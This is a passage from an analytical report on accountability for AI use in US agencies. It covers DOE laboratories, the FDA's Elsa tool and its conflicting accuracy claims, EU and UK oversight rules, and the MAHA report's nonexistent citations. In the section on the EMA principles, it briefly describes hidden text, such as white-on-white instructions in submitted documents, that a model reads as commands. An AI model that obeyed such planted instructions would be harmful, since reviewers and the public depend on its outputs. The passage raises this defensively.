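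Contractors run most of the national laboratories, and the department's policy leaves their use of AI to existing federal rules. The legal definition of "agency" in M-25-21 excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, but the memorandum also covers AI used "on behalf of" an agency. One could therefore argue either way about whether it covers a chatbot at Oak Ridge. The department evidently regards at least some laboratory tools as covered, since it includes them in its inventory.

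A laboratory scientist's duty to know an AI tool's limits comes mainly from the laboratory's own guidance, such as Berkeley Lab's, and from journals and peer reviewers. The federal rules that still apply to her are mostly about other things. Federal law and departmental orders govern information security and data handling, the laboratory's contract adds further duties, and nuclear facilities have their own safety and quality-assurance regulations. The federal definition of research misconduct includes fabrication but excludes honest error, so it would rarely apply to a chemist who copied an invented citation in good faith.

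A research exemption is reasonable because someone studying how a model fails has to be free to let it fail, and approval for every experiment would be slow. But the exemption depends on what a scientist is doing, not on which tool she uses. Stuski and Wells (2025), in *Joulix Demonstration Session*, said that all federal staff and contractors at the department could use Joulix, and Bordoloi (2026) put its users at more than 21,000. A federal scientist might use it to summarize papers for an article, then to summarize maintenance reports for her director. The policy covers only the second use, although the tool can leave out an important finding in either summary.

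Some laboratory staff have also used tools that the department had not finished evaluating. FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok* reported that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had been trying out Grok since June 2025 to answer general questions, summarize information and create documents. According to the inventory, testing and the impact assessment were still in progress. OMB exempts small, short pilots from its minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, so the pilot may have followed the rules. Anyone who relied on a Grok summary still had to judge the tool without the results of the testing and assessment.

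### An error that nobody clearly owns

| | User | Official who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for | Each output used in a work product | The decision to use a tool for a kind of task |
| Decides | Every time | Before deployment, and again if the agency reassesses the tool |
| Has to know | That output may be false or biased, what data the tool may receive, its cut-off date | The tool's risks; for high-impact uses, also the impact assessment and the reviewer's comments |
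| Evidence of that knowledge | None specified before the training rules | For high-impact uses, a signature on the assessment |

Suppose a federal engineer at one of the Department of Energy's site offices has to recommend which of 60 roofs to replace first. An AI tool extracts each roof's damaged area from its latest inspection report, and he ranks the roofs by those figures. Last year, the head of his division tested the tool on 200 old reports, found two wrong figures, and accepted the risk. She considered a 1% error rate tolerable for budget planning because staff have to check the output anyway. The rules did not require her test because the use isn't high-impact.

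The engineer compares ten of the 60 figures with the reports and finds no mistakes. However, the tool copied an old figure from three other reports, because one inspection firm recently switched to a form that shows the previous inspection's figure next to the current one. Checking ten figures seems reasonable for a budget ranking when the tool has a 1% error rate, but a random sample of that size had a 57% chance of missing all three errors. In the engineer's table, one of those roofs appears to be in far better condition than it is, so it goes to the bottom of the list. The next winter, it collapses onto a storeroom of instruments.

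Formally, the engineer is responsible because he relied on the output, and he certainly has to correct the ranking. But he matched his check to the risk, as the policy required, and he judged that risk partly by his division head's test. She had tested the tool on the right kind of report, but before the new form existed. She accepted a few errors because she expected him to check for them, and her test was his reason for checking lightly.

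Correcting the ranking leaves the tool unchanged, and other engineers may be using it on the same form. The division head is the person who can warn them, but only if she hears about the error. P 203.1 requires staff to report unanticipated incidents to the chief AI officer only when the incidents have a significant legal or binding effect. M-26-04 requires agencies to have a process for reporting untruthful output. A wrong roof measurement might qualify, but few engineers would think to report one under an order against woke AI.

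The evidence may also be gone. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that agencies may destroy some "intermediary" AI records once the next record exists. If the tool's table of extracted figures counts as an intermediary record, the engineer could have properly deleted it after finishing the ranking.

The division head could have prevented most of this with a short note to her staff listing the forms she had tested. The engineer would then have known to check the three reports on the new form, which would have taken less time than checking ten at random, as he did. No federal rule requires such a note for an ordinary use of AI.

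### European and British versions of the duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) is more exact about what a person must know. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design and deliver it so that the people overseeing it can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and watch for malfunctions. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result. The list is specific enough for an agency to build a course around, though critics doubt that people can reliably do everything on it.

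Salvagnini's rule and P 203.1 require employees to understand the tool, while the EU article also makes the supplier responsible for providing a tool that employees can understand. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it, and Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Such instructions would help an American division head, because a general model card is a poor substitute for them.

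These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and operating critical infrastructure. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even after those dates, a chatbot that helps a geologist draft a report will normally fall outside the high-risk category.

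The British rule covers that geologist. The first of ten principles in the UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) is "You know what AI is and what its limitations are." It applies to officials using any kind of AI, however small the task. They should learn what the technology can and cannot do, use techniques that make its output more accurate, and have a process for testing it. But the playbook is guidance rather than law, and although it directs officials to training, they don't have to show that they have learned anything.

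Of these rules, only M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the people who operate an AI system as well as train them. The requirement applies only to high-impact uses, sets no standard for operators to meet, and lets each agency decide how often to assess them. NASA's modelling standard is stricter about evidence because it requires reports to state the users' training and experience. An AI-assisted memo could include a similar statement, such as "The author has used this tool twice before."

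## Elsa, the AI tool used by reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs and many medical devices can be sold in the United States. In June 2025 it gave all its staff a generative AI tool called Elsa. That month its chief AI officer told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when it works on documents, while the tool carried a warning that it can make mistakes. Reviewers who wanted to know the tool's limitations, as Salvagnini had asked of NASA's staff, therefore had two conflicting official descriptions.

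### What a reviewer produces and signs

When a company applies to sell a new drug, the FDA assigns specialists in medicine, statistics, toxicology, manufacturing and other fields to the application. Each examines part of it, sometimes rerunning the company's analyses, and writes a review with a recommendation. A senior official, often the director of a division or office, signs the letter that approves the drug or explains what the application lacks.

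Device reviewers do similar work. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) gives the example of a new surgical implant, for which the reviewer may have to combine information from earlier submissions, clearances of related devices, the main clinical trial, and reports of problems with devices already in use.

FDA's regulations require authors to sign and date the documents they add to the file on a decision. The file must also include individual employees' recommendations and any significant disagreements. A reviewer is therefore accountable by name for her own analysis, and the director is accountable for relying on it.

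The FDA's launch announcement described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarizing. It could summarize adverse events (harm that patients suffered while using a product), compare product labels, and write code for databases. The agency was also using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and to pick factories for inspection.

Most of these tasks come before the reviewer's judgment. She still decides whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, but a summary of 300 adverse events may determine which reports she reads in full. If the summary merges two deaths into one, she could still use the wrong count even if she reasons carefully. Comparing labels is less worrying, because ordinary software can list every changed word, and Elsa only has to help explain which changes matter.

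*FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* (McKay, 2025) quotes an FDA spokesperson as saying that the agency's experts "retain full responsibility for reviewing and verifying all information" before a decision. This is the same as NASA's rule, but with a more explicit duty to check. Susan Lee, a lawyer at Goodwin Procter, asked McKay how much human oversight a decision needs to be the agency's rather than Elsa's. A court would look for the answer in the decision file. If an Elsa summary shaped the review and nobody kept it, the file would have the reviewer's signature but not the text the reviewer relied on.

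### Four versions in eleven months

The FDA announced its first AI-assisted scientific review on 8 May 2025, and Commissioner Marty Makary ordered every part of the agency to adopt the technology by 30 June. The agency launched Elsa on 2 June, four weeks early. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool 'Elsa' ahead of schedule*, quoted Makary as saying that work that had taken one reviewer two to three days "now takes six minutes".

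Versions 2.0 and 3.0 followed within months and, according to Athni, brought only incremental improvements. FDA also replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, but Athni gives no date or reason for the change. FDA released version 4.0 on 6 May 2026, together with HALO, a data platform that consolidates more than 40 of the agency's data sources and systems.

| | Elsa 1.0, June 2025 | Elsa 4.0, May 2026 |
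|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini |
| Hosting | Amazon's GovCloud | Google Cloud |
| Documents | Staff upload them or choose a document library | Elsa can also search FDA's own systems, as the agency connects it to HALO |
| Web | No access | Searches "refreshed secure web data" |
| Main functions | Reading, writing, summarizing, code | Also custom agents, data analysis, charts and searchable scans |

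(Athni puts the first version on Google's cloud too, but Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) reported at the time that FDA had built it on Amazon's.)

Jeremy Walsh, then the chief AI officer, summed up version 4.0 by saying that staff used to bring data to Elsa and "now, Elsa sits on top of our data". This could save a lot of work, because FDA officials estimated that staff had spent about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review, according to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), an account of a food and drug law conference.

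When a reviewer uploaded five test reports, she knew the answer could draw only on those five. Now Elsa searches a vast number of files, and she may not notice if it misses the one that matters. Web search raises a similar problem. FDA describes it as a new feature but also maintains that Elsa "is not connected to the internet". Presumably the tool searches stored copies of web pages, in which case she needs to know how old they are.

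Wider access also creates a legal risk. Turow, a lawyer at Skadden, notes that FDA is not allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's. Sridhar Mantha, then acting chief information officer, said that HALO keeps data "compartmentalized and segmented by center" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). But one center reviews most new drugs, so segmenting by center would not separate the data of two rival drug makers. FDA may well have finer controls, but the reviewer who signs still has to be able to tell whose data a summary came from.

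### Conflicting statements about Elsa's limits

RAPS's *FDA* (2025), an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports on the public session where Walsh made his claim. He said Elsa "forces citations" when staff work on documents, so it is "not allowed to come up with figments of its imagination". He later clarified that this applied only to document libraries. Without them, Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model.

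A month later, CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said that it made up studies, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. The two groups may overlap.

| Date | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Elsa's own warning (Al-Faruque) | "Elsa can make mistakes. Please verify responses." |
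| June 2025 | Walsh at the conference (RAPS) | Elsa can't hallucinate when it works on documents |
| June 2025 | Walsh, clarifying (RAPS) | True only with document libraries and forced citations |
| July 2025 | Three employees (Gizmodo) | Elsa invents studies and misrepresents research |
| July 2025 | Walsh to CNN | Elsa is no different from many other language models |
| May 2026 | FDA's announcement | Human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and use of output |

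Makary told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa or attend the training. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent, told Engadget that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and on people who had never used the current version (*FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*, 2025). The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reported a more candid answer from Walsh.

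Six interviews can't establish an error rate in an agency where, by Walsh's count, around 6,000 people used Elsa each week. But the three employees described known failures of language models, as Walsh conceded. The favourable evidence is equally limited. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, interviewed a reviewer who had uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them and checked the answers. The reviewer found "two minor mistakes" and was pleased with the tool. This is the most useful testimony on record because the reviewer checked Elsa's answers, but it would be more useful if it included the number of answers.

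That reviewer suspected that Elsa's errors came from its training data, which ended in April 2024. The cutoff would explain Elsa's answer to two officials that Robert Califf was still FDA commissioner, but not an invented study or a mistake about a report the user has just uploaded.

Most of these statements are compatible if Elsa was reliable with document libraries and unreliable without them. A reviewer would then have to know whether Elsa was using a library. NBC Palm Springs (2025), which carried CNN's report, added that Elsa could not open many of the documents relevant to a review. A reviewer could therefore easily have ended up using Elsa without a library.

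Even Walsh's narrower claim depends on what counts as a hallucination. He seems to have meant material with no source. The European Medicines Agency defines the term more broadly, to include plausible output that deviates from what the user supplied. Under that definition, a wrong summary of a real trial is also a hallucination, and forcing the tool to cite sources cannot rule it out.

### What forced citations can prevent

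The FDA has not published the details of how Elsa enforces citations, but such systems generally work in four steps. The software divides the documents into passages and labels each one. It searches for the passages closest to the user's question and puts them in the prompt. The model has to attach a label to every statement it writes. Ordinary code then checks that all the labels belong to real passages and rejects the answer if any does not.

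The last step is important because it does not rely on the model. A model can easily invent a study's title, but it can't add the study to the library, so a label for it would fail the check. If the system also requires quotations, the code can compare them with the source character by character.

No check this simple can establish whether a statement follows from the passage it cites. Suppose a trial report states that 4 of 200 patients on the high dose suffered liver injury, and none of the 200 on the low dose. Elsa might write that "the low dose caused liver injury in 4 of 200 patients". The citation label is valid, and the document, the page and both numbers are real. A reviewer who clicks on the citation will find the right paragraph, but if she is in a hurry she may see "4 of 200" and not notice that it refers to the high dose.

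The search can also miss a later safety update with three more cases, which would make the total wrong even if every sentence matched its source. Adam Rodman, a professor of medicine at Harvard, warned in BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* that the errors left after retrieval may be "harder to spot".

Steven Musser, a senior official in FDA's foods program, told the law conference that AI does not assess the quality of evidence, a limitation that no citation system would fix. It may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering how well the studies were designed. All 103 citations could be correct, and a toxicologist might still side with the three if the 100 all relied on the same flawed test. Musser's warning is much more useful to reviewers than Walsh's assurance because it shows that they have to assess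 the quality of the evidence themselves.

Mantha told the same audience that FDA's system retrieves information "with full traceability". Traceability makes checking quicker, but somebody still has to do it.

### When checking cancels the time saved

One FDA employee told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Whether a reviewer has the time depends on a simple calculation:

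net saving = drafting time saved − (number of claims × minutes to check each)

The figures below are invented. In the first case, a reviewer asks Elsa to summarize a meeting she attended. In the second, she asks for a review of the published literature on a drug's effects on the liver.

| Invented figures | Meeting summary | Literature review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time saved | 50 minutes | 900 minutes |
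| Claims to check | 20 | 80 |
| Minutes per claim | 1 | 12 |
| Total checking time | 20 minutes | 960 minutes |
| Net saving | 30 minutes | −60 minutes |

Elsa saves eighteen times as much drafting time on the literature review as on the meeting summary, yet the reviewer loses an hour overall. She can check the meeting summary mostly from memory, but for the literature review she has to find each study, read the relevant part and decide whether it supports the sentence. Most of the 900 minutes were reading time, and she has to do that reading to check the draft.

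Elsa saves her time only if the average check takes less than the drafting time saved divided by the number of claims, which is 2.5 minutes for the meeting summary and 11.25 minutes for the literature review. If Elsa supplied the exact sentence behind each claim, with a link to the page, a check might take 4 minutes instead of 12. Checking the literature review would then take 320 minutes, leaving a saving of 580 minutes, or nearly ten hours. The quicker check would catch the confusion over the liver injuries if she read the sentence properly, but it wouldn't tell her whether the trial was any good.

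The formula is generous to the tool. It leaves out the time needed to correct errors and to search for missing studies.

Makary did not say whether the six minutes in his example included any checking. If two working days are 16 hours, a six-minute draft saves 954 minutes, and checking claims at 12 minutes each would use up that time by the 80th claim. The task may have had far fewer claims, or the reviewer may have known the material well enough to check it at a glance. But six minutes is the time taken to draft, and an agency that plans its staffing around that figure will leave too little time for the checking that the agency requires.

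FDA has already lost many of the people who would check Elsa's output. Its parent department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some in May. Athni warns that sudden cuts could leave the agency unable to verify that output consistently. In November 2026, BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* described the agency as still understaffed.

Rudolf Rojas, a security official at the Department of Agriculture, has drawn the opposite conclusion from cuts at his department. In FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, he argued that government no longer has the resources for a person to oversee every AI task, and preferred tight limits on what AI agents can access. Those limits suit his work in network security, where they can stop an agent from deleting files, but they don't prevent errors of analysis such as miscounting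 cases of liver injury.

### What a reviewer knows after the model changes

Suppose a reviewer used Elsa every day while it ran on Claude. She learned that it copied tables accurately but tended to drop the footnotes, so she always checked the footnotes. Then FDA switched to Gemini, which might keep the footnotes but confuse the columns. She would now be checking the wrong place, and would probably feel more confident than a colleague who had just started.

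When Elsa changes, a reviewer still knows how language models generally fail, what a trial report should contain, and which numbers in a safety review matter most. But she can't assume that her sense of how often Elsa is wrong, or the April 2024 cut-off, still applies. Columbia's engineers made a comparable mistake when they relied on what they had learned about the program Crater from small debris, although in their case the debris, not the program, had changed.

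By the reasoning in the health department's reply to CNN, complaints about an old version of Elsa don't count against the current one. The same reasoning rules out praise for an old version as evidence in the current one's favour, including the reviewer's two minor mistakes and Makary's six minutes.

A reviewer could keep ten questions about an application she knows thoroughly and ask them of each new version of Elsa. This would take perhaps half an hour and might well reveal a new weakness, but it couldn't establish that the tool is reliable. Even if all ten answers were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 correct answers out of 300. No reviewer has time to ask 300 questions after each update, but the agency does, because it only has to run the test once for all reviewers.

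### What FDA has published about Elsa's accuracy

Turow reports that FDA uses an automated framework, REN Bench, to test language models' output against the agency's own datasets. The agency does not appear to have published any results, so a reviewer, or a company whose drug is under review, can't look up how often Elsa misreads a trial report or whether the change to Gemini made it better or worse.

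Most of the published numbers measure use, not whether the answers were right. In December 2025, the FDA reported that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa voluntarily. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress in April 2026 that over 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026).

At the law conference, officials gave one accuracy figure, 98%, for AI that blacks out confidential business information before the agency releases documents to the public. They didn't explain what they had counted. If it means that the software judges 98 of every 100 passages correctly, a release with 2,000 passages would contain about 40 mistakes. Some would hide harmless text, and others could reveal a trade secret.

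FDA expects more from the companies it regulates. Its draft guidance of January 2025 proposed a seven-step process to show that an AI model is credible enough for its role in an application. In August 2026 its device center published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the paper considers testing devices against benchmarks before sale, repeating the tests afterwards, and having clinicians review samples of the output. It also lists limited visibility into other companies' underlying models as a risk.

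Elsa has the same weakness because it runs on a model that FDA did not build. A device that advises patients deserves stricter rules than a tool for trained reviewers, and neither document was a binding requirement. FDA may also be doing all of this internally. But publishing the results would take little effort, and reviewers could then rely on better evidence than an official's assurance.

According to the May 2026 announcement, experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Reviewers can verify an output, but it is hard to see how they could verify all the inputs when the tool searches dozens of data sources. Nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind an answer the way a statistician follows a formula. This makes reviewers responsible for checks they can't fully perform, and they would presumably be blamed for any failure.

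Outsiders can't always tell where the FDA has used Elsa. FDA officials had stated publicly that the agency did not use AI for enforcement letters, but at the law conference, according to Turow, officials acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug and device promotion. A company that receives such a letter can challenge its reasoning but would have to guess whether an error in reading the advertisement came from a person or a model.

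### Who answers for the tool

Reviewers are accountable for what they sign, but someone must also be accountable for giving them Elsa and for what the agency told them about it. By July 2026, Makary, Walsh and Mantha had all left their posts. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) quoted Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, as saying it was unclear who now led or governed the agency's AI work.

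In September the FDA created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI and appointed Jared Seehafer to it, as BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA's stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming* reported. Two months later the agency announced one council to oversee its internal use of AI and another for external policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of "Super Intelligence" in Human Foods Program* (2026). Akin's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025) had described plans for a similar pair of councils sixteen months earlier.

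So there is again a named official who could correct the record on what Elsa can and can't do. He would have to use new terminology, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". FDA (2026) has renamed its web pages accordingly. The new term is unfortunate because staff are supposed to doubt the software.

### The European medicines regulators' principles

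European regulators wrote down what they expect of their staff nine months before Elsa's launch. EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024), addressed to medicines regulators across the European network, makes twelve recommendations to users and four to the agencies that employ them. Users "must clearly understand the capabilities and limitations" of language models. Salvagnini had told NASA's staff almost exactly the same thing three months earlier.

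| | Asked of the user | Asked of the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the tool | Learn about the application and who controls it; keep learning | Consider what to tell users about it, and consider training |
| Confidential data | Check each prompt for sensitive material | Consider tools that screen prompts; protect data used to improve a model |
| Accuracy | Review all output, more closely where the risk is higher; test any code | Consider how to monitor risks |
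| Errors | Report serious ones to the right team | Share experience with other agencies |

The most practical recommendation is to have the model use only the supplied files and quote exact sentences that the user can look up. In the invented literature review, this reduced checking time from 12 minutes a claim to 4. EMA also points out that a model's training data may contain nothing relevant to a regulator's question, because regulators often deal with new substances. An official reviewing the first drug of its kind should therefore expect less from the model's general knowledge than one reviewing a new brand of ibuprofen.

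EMA's recommendations also cover hidden text, a danger that FDA's on-screen warning did not mention. A document can contain text that a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page, but that the model reads as an instruction. EMA advises users to be careful when they paste text and to make sure they trust the source of any raw data. Regulators can't simply trust their sources, since most of their documents come from companies with a lot of money at stake. With a system like HALO, the reviewer might not paste anything, so the agency would have to screen documents for hidden text.

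Some of the advice is weaker, such as asking a model to confirm its own answer. Another suggestion is that users redraft any output that is new information to them, to avoid plagiarism. That may solve the copyright problem, but rewording a false claim leaves it false and makes it harder to trace.

The wording is much firmer for users than for agencies. Users should review all output, while agencies should mostly "consider" measures, including whether to make any training mandatory. None of the four recommendations to agencies is to measure how often a model errs on regulatory tasks and tell staff the result. EMA acknowledges that validating these tools is challenging, and it is surely harder for a single assessor with a deadline than for an agency. Without an error rate, the assessor has little basis for deciding how closely to review an output.

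EMA called the principles a living document and promised regular updates, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The agency still offered them to staff on its website in June 2026, and it does not appear to have published a revised edition. The 2024 text only briefly mentions tools that retrieve an organization's own data, so it gives assessors no advice on how to find out which files such a tool has searched or missed.

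## The 2025 children's health report that cited studies that do not exist

On 22 May 2025, eleven days before the FDA launched Elsa, a presidential commission released a report on chronic illness among American children. At least seven of the sources it cited appear not to exist. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who chaired the commission and whose department includes the FDA, had described the report as "gold-standard" science. Nobody in the government has publicly explained how those citations got into the report.

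President Trump set up the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission in February 2025 and gave it 100 days to deliver its assessment. According to Firstpost's *False citations* (2025), a Reuters story, the commission had 14 members. They were cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, including FDA commissioner Marty Makary, OMB director Russell Vought and White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) director Michael Kratsios. The commission blamed children's poor health on diet, chemicals, inactivity and stress, and too much medication.

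### What reporters found in the footnotes

A week after the release, the Washington news outlet NOTUS contacted researchers named in the footnotes. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reports that Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, was surprised to be listed as the first author of a JAMA Pediatrics paper on teenagers' mental health during the pandemic. She studies the subject, but she had not written that paper, and it was not in the journal issue cited.

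NOTUS found at least seven such sources and gave details of four. AFP made its own enquiries, and the publisher of the journal Pediatrics told it that the 2008 paper had not appeared there. International Business Times carried AFP's findings in *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*.

| Supposed study | What the report used it for | Who denied it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
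| Keyes and others, on mental health in the pandemic | 20–25% of adolescents had anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive ones | Keyes | A report by the health policy organization KFF, with figures of 21% and 17% |
| Shah and others (2008), on drug advertising | Advertising led to more ADHD prescriptions | The journal's publisher | A 2013 New York Times article |
| Findling and others (2009), on advertising of psychiatric drugs | Advertising led to more antidepressant prescriptions | Findling's university | A 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
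| Farber and others, on asthma | Doctors overprescribe in 25–40% of mild cases | Farber | Farber's real study of one Medicaid plan in Texas, without the percentages |

House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) later listed two more by title, one on titanium dioxide and one on stress and inflammation. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, instead counted four invented titles and three real articles whose findings the report had mischaracterized. The White House replaced all seven references, which suggests it agreed that each had a problem.

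The invented references listed well-known journals and realistic digital object identifiers, the permanent links that publishers assign to articles. The link for Keyes's supposed paper led to an error page.

NOTUS also found that the commission had cited real studies for claims they did not support. The commission cited one review as evidence that therapy works as well as psychiatric medicine or better, but a statistician who worked on it told NOTUS that the review had only compared antidepressants with each other and with a placebo. The commission also cited a study of college students as evidence about screens and children's sleep.

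The Washington Post then went through all the references in an early copy of the report. In its story, which the Daily Herald ran as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, the Post counted 522 footnotes to scientific research, at least 37 of which appeared more than once. Nearly half of the references included links, and at least 21 of the links were dead.

### How strong the evidence of AI use is

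Footnotes 2 and 134 contained the string "oaicite", which ChatGPT users have reported finding in the chatbot's output. Because the string has no other obvious source, someone almost certainly used ChatGPT to find or format at least those two references.

The two markers don't prove that ChatGPT invented the missing studies. One was attached to a real article, a guide to baby formula from the New York Times's Wirecutter, and neither of the marked footnotes is among the five nonexistent sources for which the House Democrats gave note numbers. ChatGPT is still by far the most likely explanation, because language models readily make up references. Another clue is that the commission twice cited a U.S. News & World Report story about school recess, by Kate Rix, and named a different wrong author each time.

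The repeated footnotes are weaker evidence of AI use, because a long report can properly cite the same study several times. The misread studies are weaker still, because officials were misreporting research long before 2022, although Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Tuquero that AI tools can write incorrect summaries of research that sound confident.

When reporters asked whether the commission had used AI, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt deferred to the health department. The department did not comment on the subject to NOTUS and referred AFP's questions to the White House. It is therefore still unknown who used the chatbot, what they asked it, and whether it wrote any of the report's text as well as its references.

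### The corrections

The White House had started to fix citations before NOTUS published its story. A version of the report dated 27 May, two days earlier, marked five footnotes as corrected or updated. Based on the note numbers that the House Energy and Commerce Democrats gave, the five included note 2, which had contained one of the ChatGPT markers, and note 126, which had cited the nonexistent study on titanium dioxide. Unless the numbering had shifted, somebody had worked on both notes but apparently either didn't realize what the errors meant or didn't get the rest of the references checked.

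The White House replaced the seven sources within hours of the story's publication on the morning of 29 May and removed the second marker that evening. NOTUS found that at least 18 citations had changed. The White House also stopped marking its changes and deleted the notes about the earlier ones, so by June nothing in the report showed that its evidence had changed. David Michaels, an epidemiologist, pointed out that scientific journals note their corrections as a basic practice.

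Some of the replacement citations were also wrong. The White House substituted a paper by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers to support the claim that therapy works better than medication in children, but Cuijpers told NOTUS that his research covered only adults. Harold Farber, the asthma specialist, still objected that the report used his Texas study to describe the whole country.

The House Democrats accused Kennedy of choosing his conclusions first and looking for sources afterwards. That is a little too strong, because the White House dropped the asthma percentages and softened the wording on advertising. But in both cases the White House started with a claim and then looked for support.

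Leavitt called the errors "formatting issues", and the department said the "minor citation and formatting errors" did not affect the report's substance. That description fits a wrong issue number and some of the dead links, but not the asthma figures, which disappeared along with the study that had supposedly produced them.

### Who answered for the report

As chair of the commission, Kennedy was the obvious official to hold accountable. At a House hearing in June 2025, he said he had not personally fact-checked the report and called the fabricated citations a "mistake", Manto reported. He insisted that the report's foundational assertions were accurate and said some citations had been "messed up for one day", although they had been in the report for a week.

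A cabinet secretary need not look up 522 references himself, but he should be able to name the person who did or admit that nobody did. When Representative Raul Ruiz asked Kennedy how the report could cite nonexistent studies under his leadership, Kennedy did not answer.

It is difficult to work out who that person might have been. The file name of the 27 May version included "DPC", presumably the White House's Domestic Policy Council, and dates and times from the preceding days. Borst (2025), in *Industry lobbyists stacked MAHA team*, used released documents to describe a White House team assigned to align priorities in the report. So at least two organizations handled the text, and neither has publicly named the people who wrote or checked the footnotes.

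Lynch, then the acting senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, asked Kennedy for the drafts, the titles and roles of everyone who had helped write them, and an account of how AI was used (Lynch, 2025). Two weeks later, the Energy and Commerce Democrats asked for the prompts as well. As members of the minority, they could not issue subpoenas on their own, and neither request appears to have received a public answer. There is also no public record of an official review of how the citations got into the report, or of any discipline. Rice University's Baker Institute published an outside review, *Assessing the Foundations of the 'Make Our Children Healthy Again' Report* (Russell and May, 2026), almost a year after the report's release.

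### What a spot check would have caught

An official who can't check every footnote might check a random sample. Suppose that exactly seven of the 522 footnotes are false and she looks up 50. That leaves 472 unchecked. The chance that the first false footnote is among them is 472/522. If it is, the chance that the second is also among them is 471/521, and so on for all seven:

P(miss all seven) = 472/522 × 471/521 × 470/520 × 469/519 × 468/518 × 467/517 × 466/516 ≈ 0.49

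Checking 50 references would take her a full afternoon, and she would still have about a 49% chance of missing every nonexistent study. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would have to check 181.

The chance of finding at least one bad reference depends heavily on how many there are. The table gives that chance for four bad references (Tuquero's count of invented titles), seven, and 18 (NOTUS's count of changed citations, some of which cited real studies).

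| Footnotes checked at random | 4 bad | 7 bad | 18 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 13% | 30% |
| 50 | 33% | 51% | 84% |
| 100 | 57% | 78% | 98% |
| Needed for a 95% chance | 275 | 181 | 79 |

The calculation assumes that she picks footnotes at random, that she recognizes every false one she checks, and that each false source appears only once. It also treats the 522 footnotes as separate items, although some repeat the same source. Random selection matters because the two invented studies on drug advertising were notes 521 and 522, so a reviewer who checked one whole chapter instead would probably have found both or neither.

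A spot check also helps only if she responds properly to what she finds. The report has seven false footnotes, so a sample of 50 contains 0.67 of them on average, and a check that finds any will often find just one. She could easily correct that one and move on, which seems to be more or less what happened on 27 May. But one invented study is evidence that whoever compiled the references didn't look them up, so the sensible response is to check all of them.

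One person spending two minutes on each of the 522 sources could have confirmed in about 17 hours whether they all existed. Software could have tested the links first and flagged the dead ones for a person to investigate. Reading each source closely enough to see whether it supported the claim would have taken about 130 hours at 15 minutes each, or more than three working weeks. The commission had 100 days and could draw on the staff of several cabinet departments.

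### The rules on the quality of government science

A USGS report on a single aquifer needs two peer reviewers and four approvals before release. It is much less clear what rules a presidential commission has to follow.

| Rule | Does it cover the commission's report? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Information Quality Act (2000) | Unclear for the commission, arguable for the health department | The agency that published the information, overseen by OMB |
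| Peer review bulletin (2004) | Unclear for the same reason | The agency, overseen by OMB in consultation with OSTP |
| Gold standard science order (2025) | Not the original release; doubtful for later versions | A senior appointee in each agency |
| Research misconduct policy (2000) | Probably not, unless the report counts as research | Research institutions and the agencies that fund them |

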